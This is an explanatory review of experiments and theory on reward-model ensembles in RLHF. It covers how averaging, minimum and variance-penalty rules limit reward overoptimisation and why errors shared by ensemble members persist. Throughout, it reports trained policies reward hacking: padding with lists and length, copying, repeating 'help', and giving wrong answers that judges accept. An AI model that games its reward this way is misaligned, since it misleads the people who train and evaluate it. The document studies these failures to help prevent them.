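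This is compatible with the finding by Gao and colleagues that a KL penalty did not improve the gold score attainable at a given KL distance, because Coste and colleagues instead compared policies after a fixed number of steps. A penalty that only slows the policy down can still leave it with a higher gold score after those steps, because the policy has not yet moved far enough to over-optimise. The experiment by Coste and colleagues therefore supports combining an ensemble with a KL penalty, but it does not show that the penalty leads to better answers at the same distance.

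Averaging helped less in reinforcement learning than in best-of-n. With the 7-million-parameter proxies, a policy trained on the mean score won 50.8 per cent of comparisons against policies trained on single proxies, so it was no better. The worst-case rule reached 57.9 per cent and the uncertainty-weighted rule 59.0. This may be because best-of-n can only choose among answers the original policy would write, whereas reinforcement learning can move the policy towards answers that one faulty reward model scores far too highly.

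The disagreement among the proxies during training fits this explanation. When the policy trained on the mean score, the variance of the five scores grew almost threefold without label noise and about 2.5-fold with it. With the uncertainty-weighted rule at λ = 0.1, the variance grew by only about 20 per cent on the noisy data. Low variance alone does not show that the answers were better, because the rule directly rewards the policy for it. But the gold scores were also higher, so in this experiment the answers with less disagreement were better on the whole.

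Coste and colleagues also published sample answers to a question about the airport closest to Seattle. A policy trained on a single proxy repeated several times that the airport was "a major hub". The policy trained with the ensemble's uncertainty-weighted rule repeated itself much less, but placed the airport about 70 miles east of the city. It is actually about 14 miles south.

### How many models, and how strong a penalty

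Ensembles with four members performed noticeably better than those with three, and usually about as well as those with five. Most reasonable values of λ worked (the best-of-n results above used 0.5), so an ensemble needs little tuning, at least in this setting. However, Coste and colleagues chose the KL penalty for each method by its final gold score, which a developer could not do without reliable human evaluation.

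Ensembles kept their advantage for all three proxy sizes, for different amounts of training data, and with 35 per cent label noise. The largest proxies needed 6,000 PPO steps because the policy changed more slowly when trained against them. In a separate run of 10,000 steps with noisy labels and a KL penalty of 0.01, the ensembles' gold scores remained stable. Coste and colleagues concluded from this that ensembles remove the need to stop training early, but one longer run is limited evidence for such a general claim.

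They also argued that ensembles are an alternative to larger reward models that takes less computation to train, because the members can all be fine-tuned from the same pretrained model, whereas a larger reward model needs a larger pretrained model. During optimisation, however, all five members must score every answer, which takes about five times as much computation as scoring with one of them.

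### With retrained reward models

Coste and colleagues suggested further work on larger models with other data and on reward models that are updated during policy training. They did not train their own reward models on the answers that the policy wrote as it changed, although developers often collect new comparisons of such answers. They also simulated the preferences, so the experiment could not test mistakes that come from human judgement.

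In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) studied retraining in a similar AlpacaFarm setting with a 410-million-parameter policy. They repeated the whole process four times. In each round, the latest policy answered 1,000 instructions, the gold model labelled the answers, and they trained a new reward model on the labels. Their ensemble consisted of the reward models from all rounds so far.

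With reward models built on a 70-million-parameter base, the mean of the ensemble was not clearly better than the newest reward model alone. With a 160-million-parameter base, the mean and the minimum improved substantially, and by the fourth round they came close to the best method, which was to train one new reward model on all the comparisons collected so far. This method uses the same labels as the ensemble but needs only one model to score the answers. Every method still showed some overoptimisation after four rounds.

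This experiment does not settle whether using five models with different seeds in each round would help. Its ensemble members came from different rounds, so the older ones had never trained on answers like those of the latest policy. Their errors on such answers could offset the benefit of combining several models.

### Tests with other models and tasks

Training on a mean score can also fail when the ensemble's members come from different model families. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen policy on the average judgement of the policy itself and three other language models, from the Llama, SmolLM and Mistral families. Accuracy on GSM8K improved at first, then declined while the average score kept rising. Accuracy was measured against stored answers, so the decline was not an artefact of a simulated judge. The experiment did not test using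 the minimum score or penalising disagreement.

Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026) did use such a penalty in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, subtracting a multiple of the standard deviation of three scores. They compared it with training on a single reward model, for summaries of Reddit posts and for AlpacaFarm instructions. The table shows how often a gold model rated the policy's answer higher than a reference answer.

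| Task | Policy | Before reinforcement learning, % | Single reward model, % | Ensemble with penalty, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | Pythia, 1B | 15.7 | 21.0 | 6.1 |
| Summaries | Qwen, 1.5B | 27.3 | 66.9 | 59.6 |
| Summaries | Pythia, 2.8B | 25.2 | 63.6 | 38.1 |
| Summaries | Qwen, 3B | 35.6 | 89.9 | 81.8 |
| AlpacaFarm | Qwen, 1.5B | 37.8 | 26.9 | 38.3 |
| AlpacaFarm | Qwen, 3B | 47.9 | 42.3 | 46.9 |

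On AlpacaFarm, the source of Coste and colleagues' data, the ensemble again did better than a single reward model. But the policy only ended up about as good as it had started, so the ensemble prevented harm without improving the policy much. On summaries, the ensemble did worse than the single reward model with all four policies.

The comparison was uneven. To keep the total size similar, each member of the ensemble was smaller than the single reward model, and there were three members, fewer than the four or five that worked best for Coste and colleagues. Ono and colleagues were also testing their own method against the ensemble, and four of the six ensemble results come from a single run. But the smaller members do not seem to explain the worst result. When the researchers repeated that experiment with three 1-billion-parameter members, each the same size as the single reward model, the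 win rate was 5.9 per cent.

*Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) states that ensembles can slow reward hacking but not prevent it. These results are closer to that summary than to Coste and colleagues' conclusion that ensembles practically eliminate overoptimisation. In one of Ono and colleagues' sample outputs, a policy trained against an ensemble began a sensible summary of a teenager's post about turning down a girl, then repeated the word "help" over and over. The gold model scored this summary far below one from the policy trained on a single reward model. Presumably all three ensemble members gave such text high scores, because if they had disagreed, the penalty would have discouraged it.

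## Ensembles trained on human preferences and the errors they share

Coste and colleagues took their preference labels from a model, and all the members of their ensembles began as copies of one pretrained model. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues at Google (2023) instead trained ensembles on human judgements and pretrained some of the members separately. Using these ensembles also led to better answers than using single reward models, but policies still learned to get undeservedly high scores from most or all of the members at once.

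### Twenty-five reward models for each task

The reward models were versions of T5, an open language model from Google. Eisenstein and colleagues pretrained five of them at each of three sizes: base (220 million parameters), large (770 million) and XL (3 billion). The five models at each size differed only in their random seed, which set the starting parameters and the sample of web text that each model was trained on. The team then fine-tuned every pretrained model five times on each task, again with different seeds, which gave 25 reward models per task and size.

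*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein et al., 2023) compares two kinds of reward model ensemble, each with five members. In a pretrain ensemble, every member comes from a different pretrained model. In a finetune ensemble, the members share a pretrained model and differ only in the fine-tuning seed. The comparison could test Gleave and Irving's suspicion that a shared pretrained model makes members too similar.

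There were three tasks:

- **TL;DR:** summarise a Reddit post. The reward models learned from the human comparisons that Stiennon and colleagues had used.
- **Helpfulness:** write an assistant's next reply in a conversation. The human comparisons came from Anthropic.
- **XSum/NLI:** summarise a news article without contradicting it. Here the reward models learned from labels that state whether one text follows from another, not from preferences.

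Two models judged the results. The first was T5-XXL, a larger T5 reward model that served as the gold reward. It was trained on the same data as the smaller reward models and might share their errors, so the team also prompted PaLM 2, a Google language model that was not trained on those data, to choose the better of two answers. PaLM 2 judged each pair eight times in each order, and the team took the majority choice. Because this was expensive, the team used PaLM 2 only for the XL reward models.

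### Equal in testing, different in use

On held-out TL;DR comparisons, the 25 XL reward models averaged 71.4 per cent accuracy with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. Accuracy varied similarly little on the other tasks and at the other model sizes. A developer who relied on this test would consider the models interchangeable.

The reward models' scores diverged once Eisenstein and colleagues used the models to select answers. They used one XL reward model to pick the best of 64 summaries or 32 replies, then scored its picks with the other reward models. The table shows how much higher the average score was than that of a single random answer.

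| Reward model that scores the picks | Rise on TL;DR | Rise on Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| The one that made them | 2.21 | 1.71 |
| Others from the same pretrained model | 1.96 | 1.51 |
| Others from different pretrained models | 1.68 | 1.38 |

On TL;DR, 89 per cent of the apparent gain remained when measured with reward models that had the same pretraining, but only 76 per cent remained with those that had different pretraining. Reward models with the same pretraining therefore tend to overrate the same answers. Developers often train a policy against one reward model and check it with a second, and these shared errors can make the check less reliable. Anthropic had used two reward models trained on separate halves of its preference data but built on models with the same pretraining data, so its check may have understated the reward hacking.

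Two XL reward models with different pretraining chose the same summary out of 64 in 26 per cent of cases, compared with 43 per cent for two that differed only in fine-tuning seed. For base models the figures were 30 and 59 per cent. Changing only the seed therefore led to more disagreement between XL models than between base models, while separate pretraining added 17 points of disagreement for XL models and 29 for base models. During reinforcement learning, the reward models' rankings of the policy's answers also diverged, especially when the KL penalty was weak.

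The general name for this is underspecification. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) describes training procedures that produce models with equal scores on held-out data but different behaviour under stress tests, depending on choices as arbitrary as the random seed. It gives examples from computer vision, medical imaging, language processing and health records. For reward models, the human comparisons determine how to score familiar answers but not the unfamiliar ones that optimisation produces.

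### A common zero for the scores

Preference training causes a problem for some aggregation rules. The Bradley-Terry loss depends only on score differences, so adding a different constant to a reward model's scores for each prompt doesn't change its loss.

Adding a constant to one member's scores for every answer to a prompt does not change the ranking by mean score, but it can change the ranking by minimum or median. Suppose two of three members score answer A two points above answer B, and the third scores B one point above A. If zero is midway between the two answers for every member, A's scores are 1, 1 and −0.5, and B's are −1, −1 and 0.5, so A has the higher minimum. If the third member scores everything on this prompt five points lower, its score is always the minimum, and B has the higher minimum even though two of the three members score A higher. Rescaling each member's scores over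 the whole dataset would not fix this, because the constant can change from prompt to prompt.

Eisenstein and colleagues added a small term to the loss,

η (r_chosen + r_rejected)², with η = 0.01.

For a given difference between the two scores, this term is smallest when the scores are equal and opposite. If the scores differ by three points, for example, the term pushes them toward +1.5 and −1.5. A score of zero then means roughly the same thing for every member of the ensemble. The XSum/NLI models didn't need this term because they learned from labels on single examples.

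### Results with best-of-n

The table shows how often T5-XXL scored the selected answer above an answer from the policy before optimisation. The ensembles used the mean of their members' scores, and n was 64 for TL;DR and 32 for Helpfulness.

| Task | Size of each reward model | Single model, % | Finetune ensemble, % | Pretrain ensemble, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR | Base | 68.5 | 70.0 | 72.1 |
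| TL;DR | Large | 79.2 | 81.4 | 85.0 |
| TL;DR | XL | 85.3 | 87.3 | 90.0 |
| Helpfulness | Base | 72.7 | 74.1 | 75.2 |
| Helpfulness | Large | 75.9 | 77.6 | 79.2 |
| Helpfulness | XL | 77.9 | 80.5 | 81.6 |

Pretrain ensembles came first in every row. On TL;DR, an ensemble of five large models did about as well as a single XL model (85.0 against 85.3 per cent), and on Helpfulness it did slightly better. The five large models have 3.9 billion parameters in total and the XL model has 3 billion, so at this size the ensemble had no obvious efficiency advantage over one bigger model.

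PaLM 2 also rated single reward models significantly lower than ensembles on both tasks. Its ratings confirmed the advantage of pretrain ensembles over finetune ensembles on TL;DR, but the difference on Helpfulness was not significant.

The choice of aggregation rule mattered little. For the XL pretrain ensemble on TL;DR, the mean reached 90.0 per cent, the mean minus the standard deviation 89.5, the median 88.9 and the minimum 88.3. The cautious rules scored slightly higher only with the smaller models on TL;DR. However, these tests applied little optimisation pressure, since best-of-n sampling with n = 64 corresponds to a KL divergence of at most 3.2 nats.

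### Results with reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning moved the policies much further. Eisenstein and colleagues trained a separate policy for each strength of the KL penalty, for 20,000 steps, which was roughly to convergence. These are the T5-XXL rewards on Helpfulness, with the mean as the rule for the ensembles:

| Reward model | Penalty 0.1 | Penalty 0.05 | Penalty 0.025 |
|---|---|---|---|
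| Single, base | 1.43 | 1.03 | −0.35 |
| Finetune ensemble, base | 1.50 | 1.50 | 0.04 |
| Pretrain ensemble, base | 1.51 | 1.75 | 1.22 |
| Single, large | 1.48 | 1.83 | 1.51 |
| Finetune ensemble, large | 1.59 | 2.09 | 2.20 |
| Pretrain ensemble, large | 1.50 | 2.10 | 2.29 |

With base models, the gold reward fell under the weakest penalty whichever reward the policy had trained on, though it fell least with the pretrain ensemble. With large models, it fell only when the policy had trained on a single reward model. On TL;DR, the gold reward also fell with finetune ensembles of large models, from 1.66 to 1.56, as the penalty weakened from 0.03 to 0.01. With pretrain ensembles, it fell only when the members were base models.

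At the XL size, separate pretraining added little to the gold reward. With the weakest KL penalty on TL;DR, the finetune ensemble reached 2.36 and the pretrain ensemble 2.37, against 1.73 for a single model. These scores are not compared at equal KL, because the same penalty can leave policies at different KL distances from the initial policy. With PaLM 2 as the judge, pretrain ensembles achieved equal or better win rates at lower KL.

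PaLM 2 also detected more reward hacking than T5-XXL did. In its evaluations, the policy's win rate fell as the policy moved away from its starting point. An evaluator trained on the same preferences as the reward models can evidently miss some reward hacking.

### The hacks that survived

Eisenstein and colleagues examined the answers of policies trained against large reward models to see what the policies were exploiting. They identified five changes that made the answers very different from those the policies had written before this training.

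| Task | Change during training | Human preference data |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | Share of answers with lists rose to about 50% | About 8% of both preferred and rejected answers |
| TL;DR | Summaries doubled in length | Preferred summaries slightly longer |
| TL;DR | Longest passage copied from the post doubled | Slight preference for copying |
| XSum/NLI | Summaries became much shorter | Not applicable |
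| XSum/NLI | Fewer summaries contained numbers | Not applicable |

The same changes appeared whether a policy trained on the mean of a pretrain ensemble or on one of its members alone. Lists were a partial exception, because only three of the five members drove their policies to produce lists about 50 per cent of the time. A majority that strongly rewards lists can raise their mean reward even if the other members neither reward nor penalise them. Among aggregation methods, the team tracked these hacks only for the mean, so the experiment does not show whether using the minimum would have limited the lists.

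On TL;DR, the policies exaggerated a real but small tendency in the human choices. The factual summaries became shorter for a simpler reason: a summary with fewer claims has fewer that can contradict the article, and one that leaves out a number cannot get it wrong. Every reward model for factual consistency is likely to reward such omissions, which would explain why ensembles of either kind improved results only slightly on XSum/NLI.

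No human raters judged whether the changed answers were worse, and some users may like lists. The counts show that the policies moved far outside the range of the human data and the ensemble did not prevent this. In one published example, every ensemble member gave a positive score to a long reply that failed to answer the user, although its gold reward was low.

### Why the members agreed on bad answers

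Disagreement between ensemble members is a useful warning when two answers are nearly equal in quality, because small differences in training can lead members to prefer different answers. Eisenstein and colleagues cite earlier work in which ensembles estimated their uncertainty well near this decision boundary but underestimated it for examples far from the training data. Optimisation pushes a policy away from the boundary, into regions where the members may all extrapolate the same trend from the training data.

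Suppose the five reward models in an ensemble have learned to add 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2 points for each extra sentence in a summary, which was roughly right for the short summaries in the training data. Ten superfluous sentences then raise the mean score by 10 points and the standard deviation by only 1.4, so the mean minus the standard deviation still rises by 8.6. A penalty on the variance, like that of Coste and colleagues, grows with the square of the number of added sentences and would eventually outweigh the added reward. With their weight of 0.5, though, the penalized score would keep rising until the policy had added 50 sentences. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) proves a related result, that when the members' scores are averaged, a growing ensemble converges on whatever bias its members share.

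Disagreement can also be high for harmless reasons. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* measured disagreement between two 8-billion-parameter reward models that differed only in their random seed. On ordinary answers, the correlation between disagreement and the gold reward was −0.05, so a penalty for disagreement would have added mostly noise. The correlation was −0.70 on answers from a policy trained to get a high score from one model and a low score from the other. Large disagreement on these answers was therefore a good sign of a bad answer, but answers selected for disagreement can't be used to measure how often both models overrate the same answer.

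### Why the simulated result was more favourable

Coste and colleagues concluded that cautious ensembles practically eliminate overoptimisation, while Eisenstein and colleagues concluded that ensembles reduce reward hacking without eliminating it. Their results are closer than their conclusions, because Coste and colleagues also saw the gold reward fall under PPO until they added a KL penalty. But the experiments differed in several ways, and neither team tested these differences separately.

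The source of the labels is the most plausible explanation. In a simulation, the gold model defines quality, including its biases. If the proxies learn one of those biases, such as a preference for long answers, exploiting it raises the gold reward and isn't detected as hacking. The Google results fit this explanation, since evaluation with PaLM 2, which unlike T5-XXL had not been exposed to the preference data, showed more hacking than evaluation with T5-XXL.

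Label noise may have contributed. The simulation reversed labels at random, without favouring any kind of answer, so combining the ensemble's members could cancel some of the resulting errors. Human labelling mistakes can consistently favour one kind of answer, such as longer summaries, and then every member learns the same mistake.

The Google policies also trained for longer, 20,000 steps against 3,000 in most of the simulated runs, so they had more time to find a weakness common to all ensemble members. But optimisation strength cannot explain the whole difference, because the simulation optimised much harder in best-of-n, with n up to 12,500. The ensemble members cannot explain it either, because Google's were generally larger and some came from separate pretraining runs, both of which should have made its ensembles more robust.

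Finally, the teams looked for different things. Coste and colleagues relied mainly on gold scores, and a reader can't tell from a curve of average scores that half the answers have turned into lists. Ensembles can also do badly under simulated judging, as Ono and colleagues' failures on summaries showed.

### Later tests with larger models

Few studies have replicated the comparison between pretrain and finetune ensembles. Google released its 15 pretrained T5 models, but none of the later experiments described here repeats the comparison with larger models and human preferences. Wolf and colleagues, for example, went back to simulated labels and small reward models. Pretraining five large models only to vary the seed would be very expensive.

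Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025) ran the closest test in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, training models of 7 and 8 billion parameters on Anthropic's human preference data. They used ensembles as baselines for their own method, InfoRM, which trains a single reward model to discard information that doesn't help predict preferences. GPT-4 compared the answers. The table gives InfoRM's wins plus half its ties, so a lower figure means a stronger baseline.

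| Rival | Qwen 7B, helpful, % | Qwen 7B, harmless, % | Llama 8B, helpful, % | Llama 8B, harmless, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single reward model | 78.9 | 81.9 | 60.2 | 81.4 |
| Ensemble, mean | 56.4 | 64.9 | 58.0 | 70.5 |
| Ensemble, minimum | 64.3 | 67.9 | 57.3 | 68.3 |
| Ensemble, variance penalty | 62.7 | 68.3 | 58.6 | 71.2 |
| Single reward model with KL penalty | 73.7 | 46.0 | 75.5 | 48.9 |

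All three ensembles did better against InfoRM than the single reward model did, though only barely on Llama's helpful answers. As in the Google experiment, no aggregation rule was clearly best. An ordinary KL penalty on a single reward model did better than any ensemble on harmlessness prompts but worse on helpfulness. The comparison is indirect, because the ensembles and the single model were each compared with InfoRM and not with each other.

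*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) also supports the idea that pretraining shapes a reward model's errors. It examined ten leading reward models built on Google's Gemma or Meta's Llama. When the models scored one-word answers to a question about the greatest thing ever, a Gemma-based model scored variants of "Love" highest and a Llama-based one scored variants of "Freedom" highest, although the same developer had trained both on the same preferences. The difference persisted when the researchers trained their own reward models on identical data. An ensemble that mixes model families should therefore be more varied than one that mixes seeds.

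The variety in models' errors may be shrinking. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that language models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable, even after allowing for their higher accuracy. This finding comes from models answering questions, not from reward models scoring answers.

Mixing model families has already failed in tests with prompted language models as judges. When *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* averaged judges from four families, the policy learned stock patterns of reasoning that most of the judges endorsed even in wrong solutions. With a single judge, giving the judge correct answers stopped the collapse in accuracy, and doing so for 1 per cent of the training problems was nearly enough to keep accuracy stable.

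Taking the minimum score did not solve the problem either. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026), a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model was trained on school arithmetic with its own judgement as the reward. In the runs where it learned to give wrong answers that its own judgement accepted, the share of wrong answers that passed under the minimum of two judges rose from 32 per cent to 54 and 61 per cent. A Qwen judge that had played no part in the training accepted 62 and 64 per cent of the wrong answers from these runs, up from 35 per cent.

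## Why averaging cannot remove a shared error

Averaging an ensemble's scores cancels errors that differ between members but keeps errors they all share. Statisticians knew this long before reward models existed, and it explains why policies could still exploit the ensembles in these experiments. In 2026, three theoretical papers worked out the consequences for policies that optimise against an ensemble, and other work measured how much error real models share.

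### How much error an average keeps

Suppose an ensemble has J members, and each member's score for an answer is the answer's true quality plus an error. Over the policy's answers to a prompt, each member's errors average zero and have variance σ², and the average correlation between two members' errors is ρ. The variance of the averaged error is the sum of all the variances and covariances, divided by J². There are J variances of σ² and J(J−1) covariances that average ρσ², so

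Var(averaged error) = [Jσ² + J(J−1)ρσ²] / J² = σ² (1/J + ρ(J−1)/J).

As the ensemble grows, the first term shrinks to nothing and the second approaches ρσ². An average of m independent errors would have variance σ²/m. Setting the two variances equal gives the effective number of members,

J_eff = J / (1 + (J−1)ρ).

With five members and a correlation of 0.6 between their errors, the variance of the average is (0.2 + 0.48)σ² = 0.68σ², so the five are equivalent to 5/3.4, or about 1.5, independent members. The standard deviation of the error falls by 18 per cent, compared with 55 per cent for five independent members. Adding more members cannot raise the effective number above 1/ρ, which is 1.67 here.

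| Correlation ρ | 2 members | 5 members | 25 members | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 5 | 25 | none |
| 0.2 | 1.67 | 2.78 | 4.31 | 5 |
| 0.4 | 1.43 | 1.92 | 2.36 | 2.5 |
| 0.6 | 1.25 | 1.47 | 1.62 | 1.67 |

Averaging five members whose errors have a correlation of 0.4 reduces error more than averaging any number with a correlation of 0.6. The last row is realistic for some tasks. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), small language models estimated quantities to the nearest order of magnitude. The errors of different models had a correlation of 0.59, so 30 models were equivalent to 1.65 independent ones.

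### What disagreement can measure

The error of member j can be written as c + u_j, where c is the error that all members make on that answer and u_j is the member's own. Averaging shrinks the u_j and leaves c. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, compared the averaged error with the disagreement D, which is the average squared distance of the members' scores from their mean. If the members are calibrated to the same scale and zero point, the expected disagreement is

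E[D] = σ² (1 − ρ)(J − 1)/J.

Adding this to the variance of the averaged error gives exactly σ², the error variance of a typical member. That variance is made up of a part that remains after averaging (0.68σ² in the example) and a part that appears as disagreement (0.32σ²). The shared error contributes nothing to D, because adding the same number to all five scores does not change their distances from the mean. Low disagreement can therefore mean that all five members are right or that all five are wrong in the same way.

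A penalty for disagreement can still help because averaging five scores leaves a fifth of the variance of the members' own errors, and optimisation favours answers for which this remaining error is large. The penalty can counter the remaining error, but not the shared error c.

Afrin and Shihab also proved that c cannot be determined from the scores alone. Suppose all five reward models add a tenth of a point for each extra sentence. The scores would be identical whether longer answers really are better by that amount or all five models overrate length. The same holds for any other feature of the answers. To tell the cases apart, a developer needs outside evidence, such as human judgements or an answer check, or an assumption about how the errors behave.

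Logic can supply some of that evidence. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) asked language models to judge pairs of contradictory claims, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". If two models each accept both claims, they share an error, and we can detect it without knowing which claim is true. In the worst case, 37 per cent of the claims that two models both accepted were false, and contradictions alone proved that at least 11 per cent were false. The method misses cases in which both models accept the false claim and reject the true one.

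Developers often measure ensemble members' errors against a stronger reward model. That model's own errors then enter every member's measured error, which makes the members' errors look more correlated than they are. Suppose the members' errors have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.2, and the stronger model's independent errors have variance 0.5. The measured correlation is (0.2 + 0.5)/(1 + 0.5) = 0.47, so five members appear equivalent to 1.7 independent ones instead of 2.8. Afrin and Shihab showed that two reference models with independent errors would remove this distortion. But suitable pairs may be hard to find. The scores of two reward models from different families had a rank correlation of 0.42 on GSM8K and −0.21 on open-ended prompts, where no answer check could show which was right.

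### How far best-of-n can exploit the remaining error

The variance describes typical answers, whereas best-of-n picks exceptional ones. Let v be the variance of the averaged error and K the number of candidates. Afrin and Shihab assumed that large errors are no more common than in a normal distribution with variance v. For any t > 0, the expected value of the largest of K errors is then at most (log K)/t + tv/2. Choosing t to make this as small as possible gives

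expected overstatement of the winning answer ≤ √(2v log K).

The expected loss of quality, compared with the best of the K candidates, is at most twice this.

With σ² = 1 and 1,000 candidates, the bound on the overstatement is 3.7 points for a single reward model, 3.1 for the ensemble of five with correlation 0.6, and still 2.9 for an unlimited number of members with that correlation. The bound depends on v log K, so choosing among 1,000 candidates with the five-member ensemble has the same bound as choosing among 1,000^0.68, or about 110, with a single model. Averaging lets a developer choose among more candidates at the same bound, but the bound still grows with K.

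The bound is loose. In Afrin and Shihab's simulations with normally distributed errors, the average overstatement never exceeded 56 per cent of its bound, and the average loss of quality never exceeded 12 per cent of its bound. The bound limits how much quality best-of-n could lose, but does not show that quality must fall. Reinforcement learning can violate the bound's assumptions, because the policy may move towards answers on which the ensemble members' errors no longer average zero.

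### Five reward models on school arithmetic

Afrin and Shihab tested all 31 combinations of five public reward models on GSM8K. Three of the models were versions of DeBERTa, a small language model, and the other two were built on Gemma, with 2 billion parameters, and Mistral, with 7 billion. A policy with 360 million parameters wrote 32 solutions to each problem. They counted the solution an ensemble chose as good if its final answer was right.

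On the 120 test problems, choosing by the mean of all five models gave a right answer 2.8 percentage points more often than choosing by a single model did on average (95 per cent interval 0.3 to 5.8). It also reduced the overstatement of the chosen solution's score by 0.107 on the calibrated scale, a much clearer effect. The table compares the rules at K = 32.

| Rule | Right answers chosen, out of 120 |
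|---|---|
| Single model that did best on other problems | 9 |
| CARE, a statistical model of shared influences on the scores | 11 |
| Mean | 12 |
| Minimum | 13 |
| Mean with a penalty for disagreement | 13 |
| Weights chosen to minimise error variance | 13 |

No rule was reliably better than the plain mean at choosing right answers, and the differences were only one to three problems. For 44 of the test problems, at least one of the 32 candidates was right, so the mean failed to choose a right answer for most of the problems that had one.

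An earlier test with other prompts measured errors against a separate reward model. For one of its two policies, averaging four judges instead of using one reduced the overstatement of the winning score from 1.19 to 0.80, but reduced the loss of quality only from 1.80 to 1.62. The four judges, from three families, were equivalent to about 1.5 independent judges, though noise in the reference model may have made this figure too low. Both tests suggest that averaging makes the winning score more accurate but improves the choice much less.

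The GSM8K test covers only one task and one policy, and it involves no reinforcement learning. Only 3 per cent of the policy's attempts were correct, so the test could have missed a moderate difference between the rules. Afrin and Shihab also tried to turn their theory into a guarantee for this task, but the 80 problems they set aside for this were far too few. They estimate that a useful guarantee would take about 100,000 pairs of answers.

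### Where a growing ensemble ends up

The theorem by Monteiro Paes and colleagues at Apple concerns policies trained with a KL penalty. For a reward r and a penalty coefficient β, the best possible policy is

π(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β),

so an answer one point better than another becomes e^(1/β) times as likely relative to it. The proof has two steps. First, if two reward functions give similar scores to the original policy's answers, the policies optimised for them earn similar gold rewards. The difference is at most a constant times the root-mean-square gap between the scores. Second, if n reward models come independently from the same training procedure, the gap between their average and the procedure's long-run mean shrinks as 1/√n. The gold reward of the policy trained on the average therefore approaches that of a policy trained on the long-run mean at the same rate. Halving the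 remaining difference takes about four times as many models.

Averaging removes all the harm only if the mean approached as members are added equals the gold reward. Suppose that mean gives an undeserved 0.3 points to answers with lists, and 8 per cent of the original policy's answers contain one. With β = 0.1, optimization multiplies the odds of a list by e³, or about 20. The share of answers with lists then rises to 64 per cent, if answers with and without lists are otherwise equally good. Adding members to the ensemble does not lower that figure. Eisenstein and colleagues observed this kind of shared hack.

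The theorem's assumption that members are independent is consistent with the correlated errors in the variance formula. Members can vary independently around their common mean, but their errors are measured from the gold reward, so each error includes the same gap between that mean and the gold reward.

The guarantee is also weak when the penalty is small. If all scores lie between −1 and 1, the constant in the proof can be as large as e^(2/β)/β, which is about 7 for β = 1 and about 5 billion for β = 0.1. This is a worst case, but it means a developer cannot work out from the theorem alone how many members are enough. Monteiro Paes and colleagues did not test ensembles. In their experiments, PPO and GRPO fell well short of the best reward possible at a given KL divergence, so a theorem about ideal policies may not closely describe real training.

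### One formula for the mean, the minimum and the variance penalty

Since the mean passes on shared errors, a more cautious rule might seem safer. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, showed that the three rules tested by Coste and colleagues are versions of one formula. Imagine an adversary who wants to lower an answer's combined score by giving more weight to the members with low scores. The adversary starts from equal weights and pays β for each nat of KL divergence from them. The lowest combined score the adversary can reach, with its payment included, is

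r̃ = −β log[(1/J) Σ exp(−R_i/β)],

where R_i is the score from member i.

- **Mean:** when β is very large, moving the weights costs too much and r̃ is the mean. This rule assumes that uncertainty about the reward can be ignored.
- **Minimum:** when β approaches zero, all the weight goes to the lowest score. This rule assumes that the most pessimistic member could be right about any answer, and ignores how many members disagree with it.
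- **Variance penalty:** if the possible scores follow a normal distribution, r̃ is exactly the mean minus the variance divided by 2β. This rule assumes that scores spread symmetrically around the mean, without a separate group of dissenters.

The table applies the formula to two answers. The suspect answer, used earlier to compare the rules, has scores of 2.0, 1.8, 2.2, 1.9 and −0.9. The sound answer has scores between 1.1 and 1.3.

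| β | Suspect answer, full formula | Suspect answer, variance penalty | Sound answer, full formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.33 | 1.33 | 1.20 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 1.20 |
| 0.1 | −0.74 | −5.30 | 1.18 |

At β = 0.1, the variance penalty lowers the suspect answer's score far below −0.9, the lowest score any member gave it. Hahami and colleagues point out that no weighting of the members could justify such a result. The normal approximation fails here because four members give similar scores and one gives a very different score.

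The formula also suggests a value for λ, the weight of the variance penalty, which Coste and colleagues had tuned by hand. If the adversary's β equals the KL penalty coefficient, then λ = 1/(2β). Hahami and colleagues equate the two for simplicity but acknowledge that they can differ. A KL coefficient of 0.01 would imply λ = 50, but the value that worked for Coste and colleagues in reinforcement learning was λ = 0.1. With five ensemble members, the variance estimate has a relative error of about 71 per cent, and reducing this to 20 per cent would take 51 members.

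Penalizing uncertainty is also a choice rather than a mathematical requirement. Hahami and colleagues derived a second formula by averaging over the uncertainty instead of assuming an adversary. For normally distributed scores, this formula adds the variance term to the mean, so uncertainty raises the reward. They argue for the cautious formula, which assumes an adversary, because training pushes a policy toward answers that the reward model overrates. Their paper contains no experiments.

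If every member overrates an answer by the same amount c, r̃ rises by exactly c, whatever the value of β.

### How correlated real models are

The largest measurements of shared error come from language models that answer questions or act as judges, tasks that are similar but not identical to scoring answers as a reward model. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) analysed multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards.

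| Leaderboard | Models | Same wrong answer when both models err, % | Expected from random errors, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| HELM | 71 | 60 | 33 |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 42 | 13 |

Models from the same developer gave the same wrong answers more often, and so did models of similar size. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when they came from different developers. Some of this agreement probably reflects questions with one especially plausible wrong answer. The cause makes little difference to an ensemble, because its members still make the same errors.

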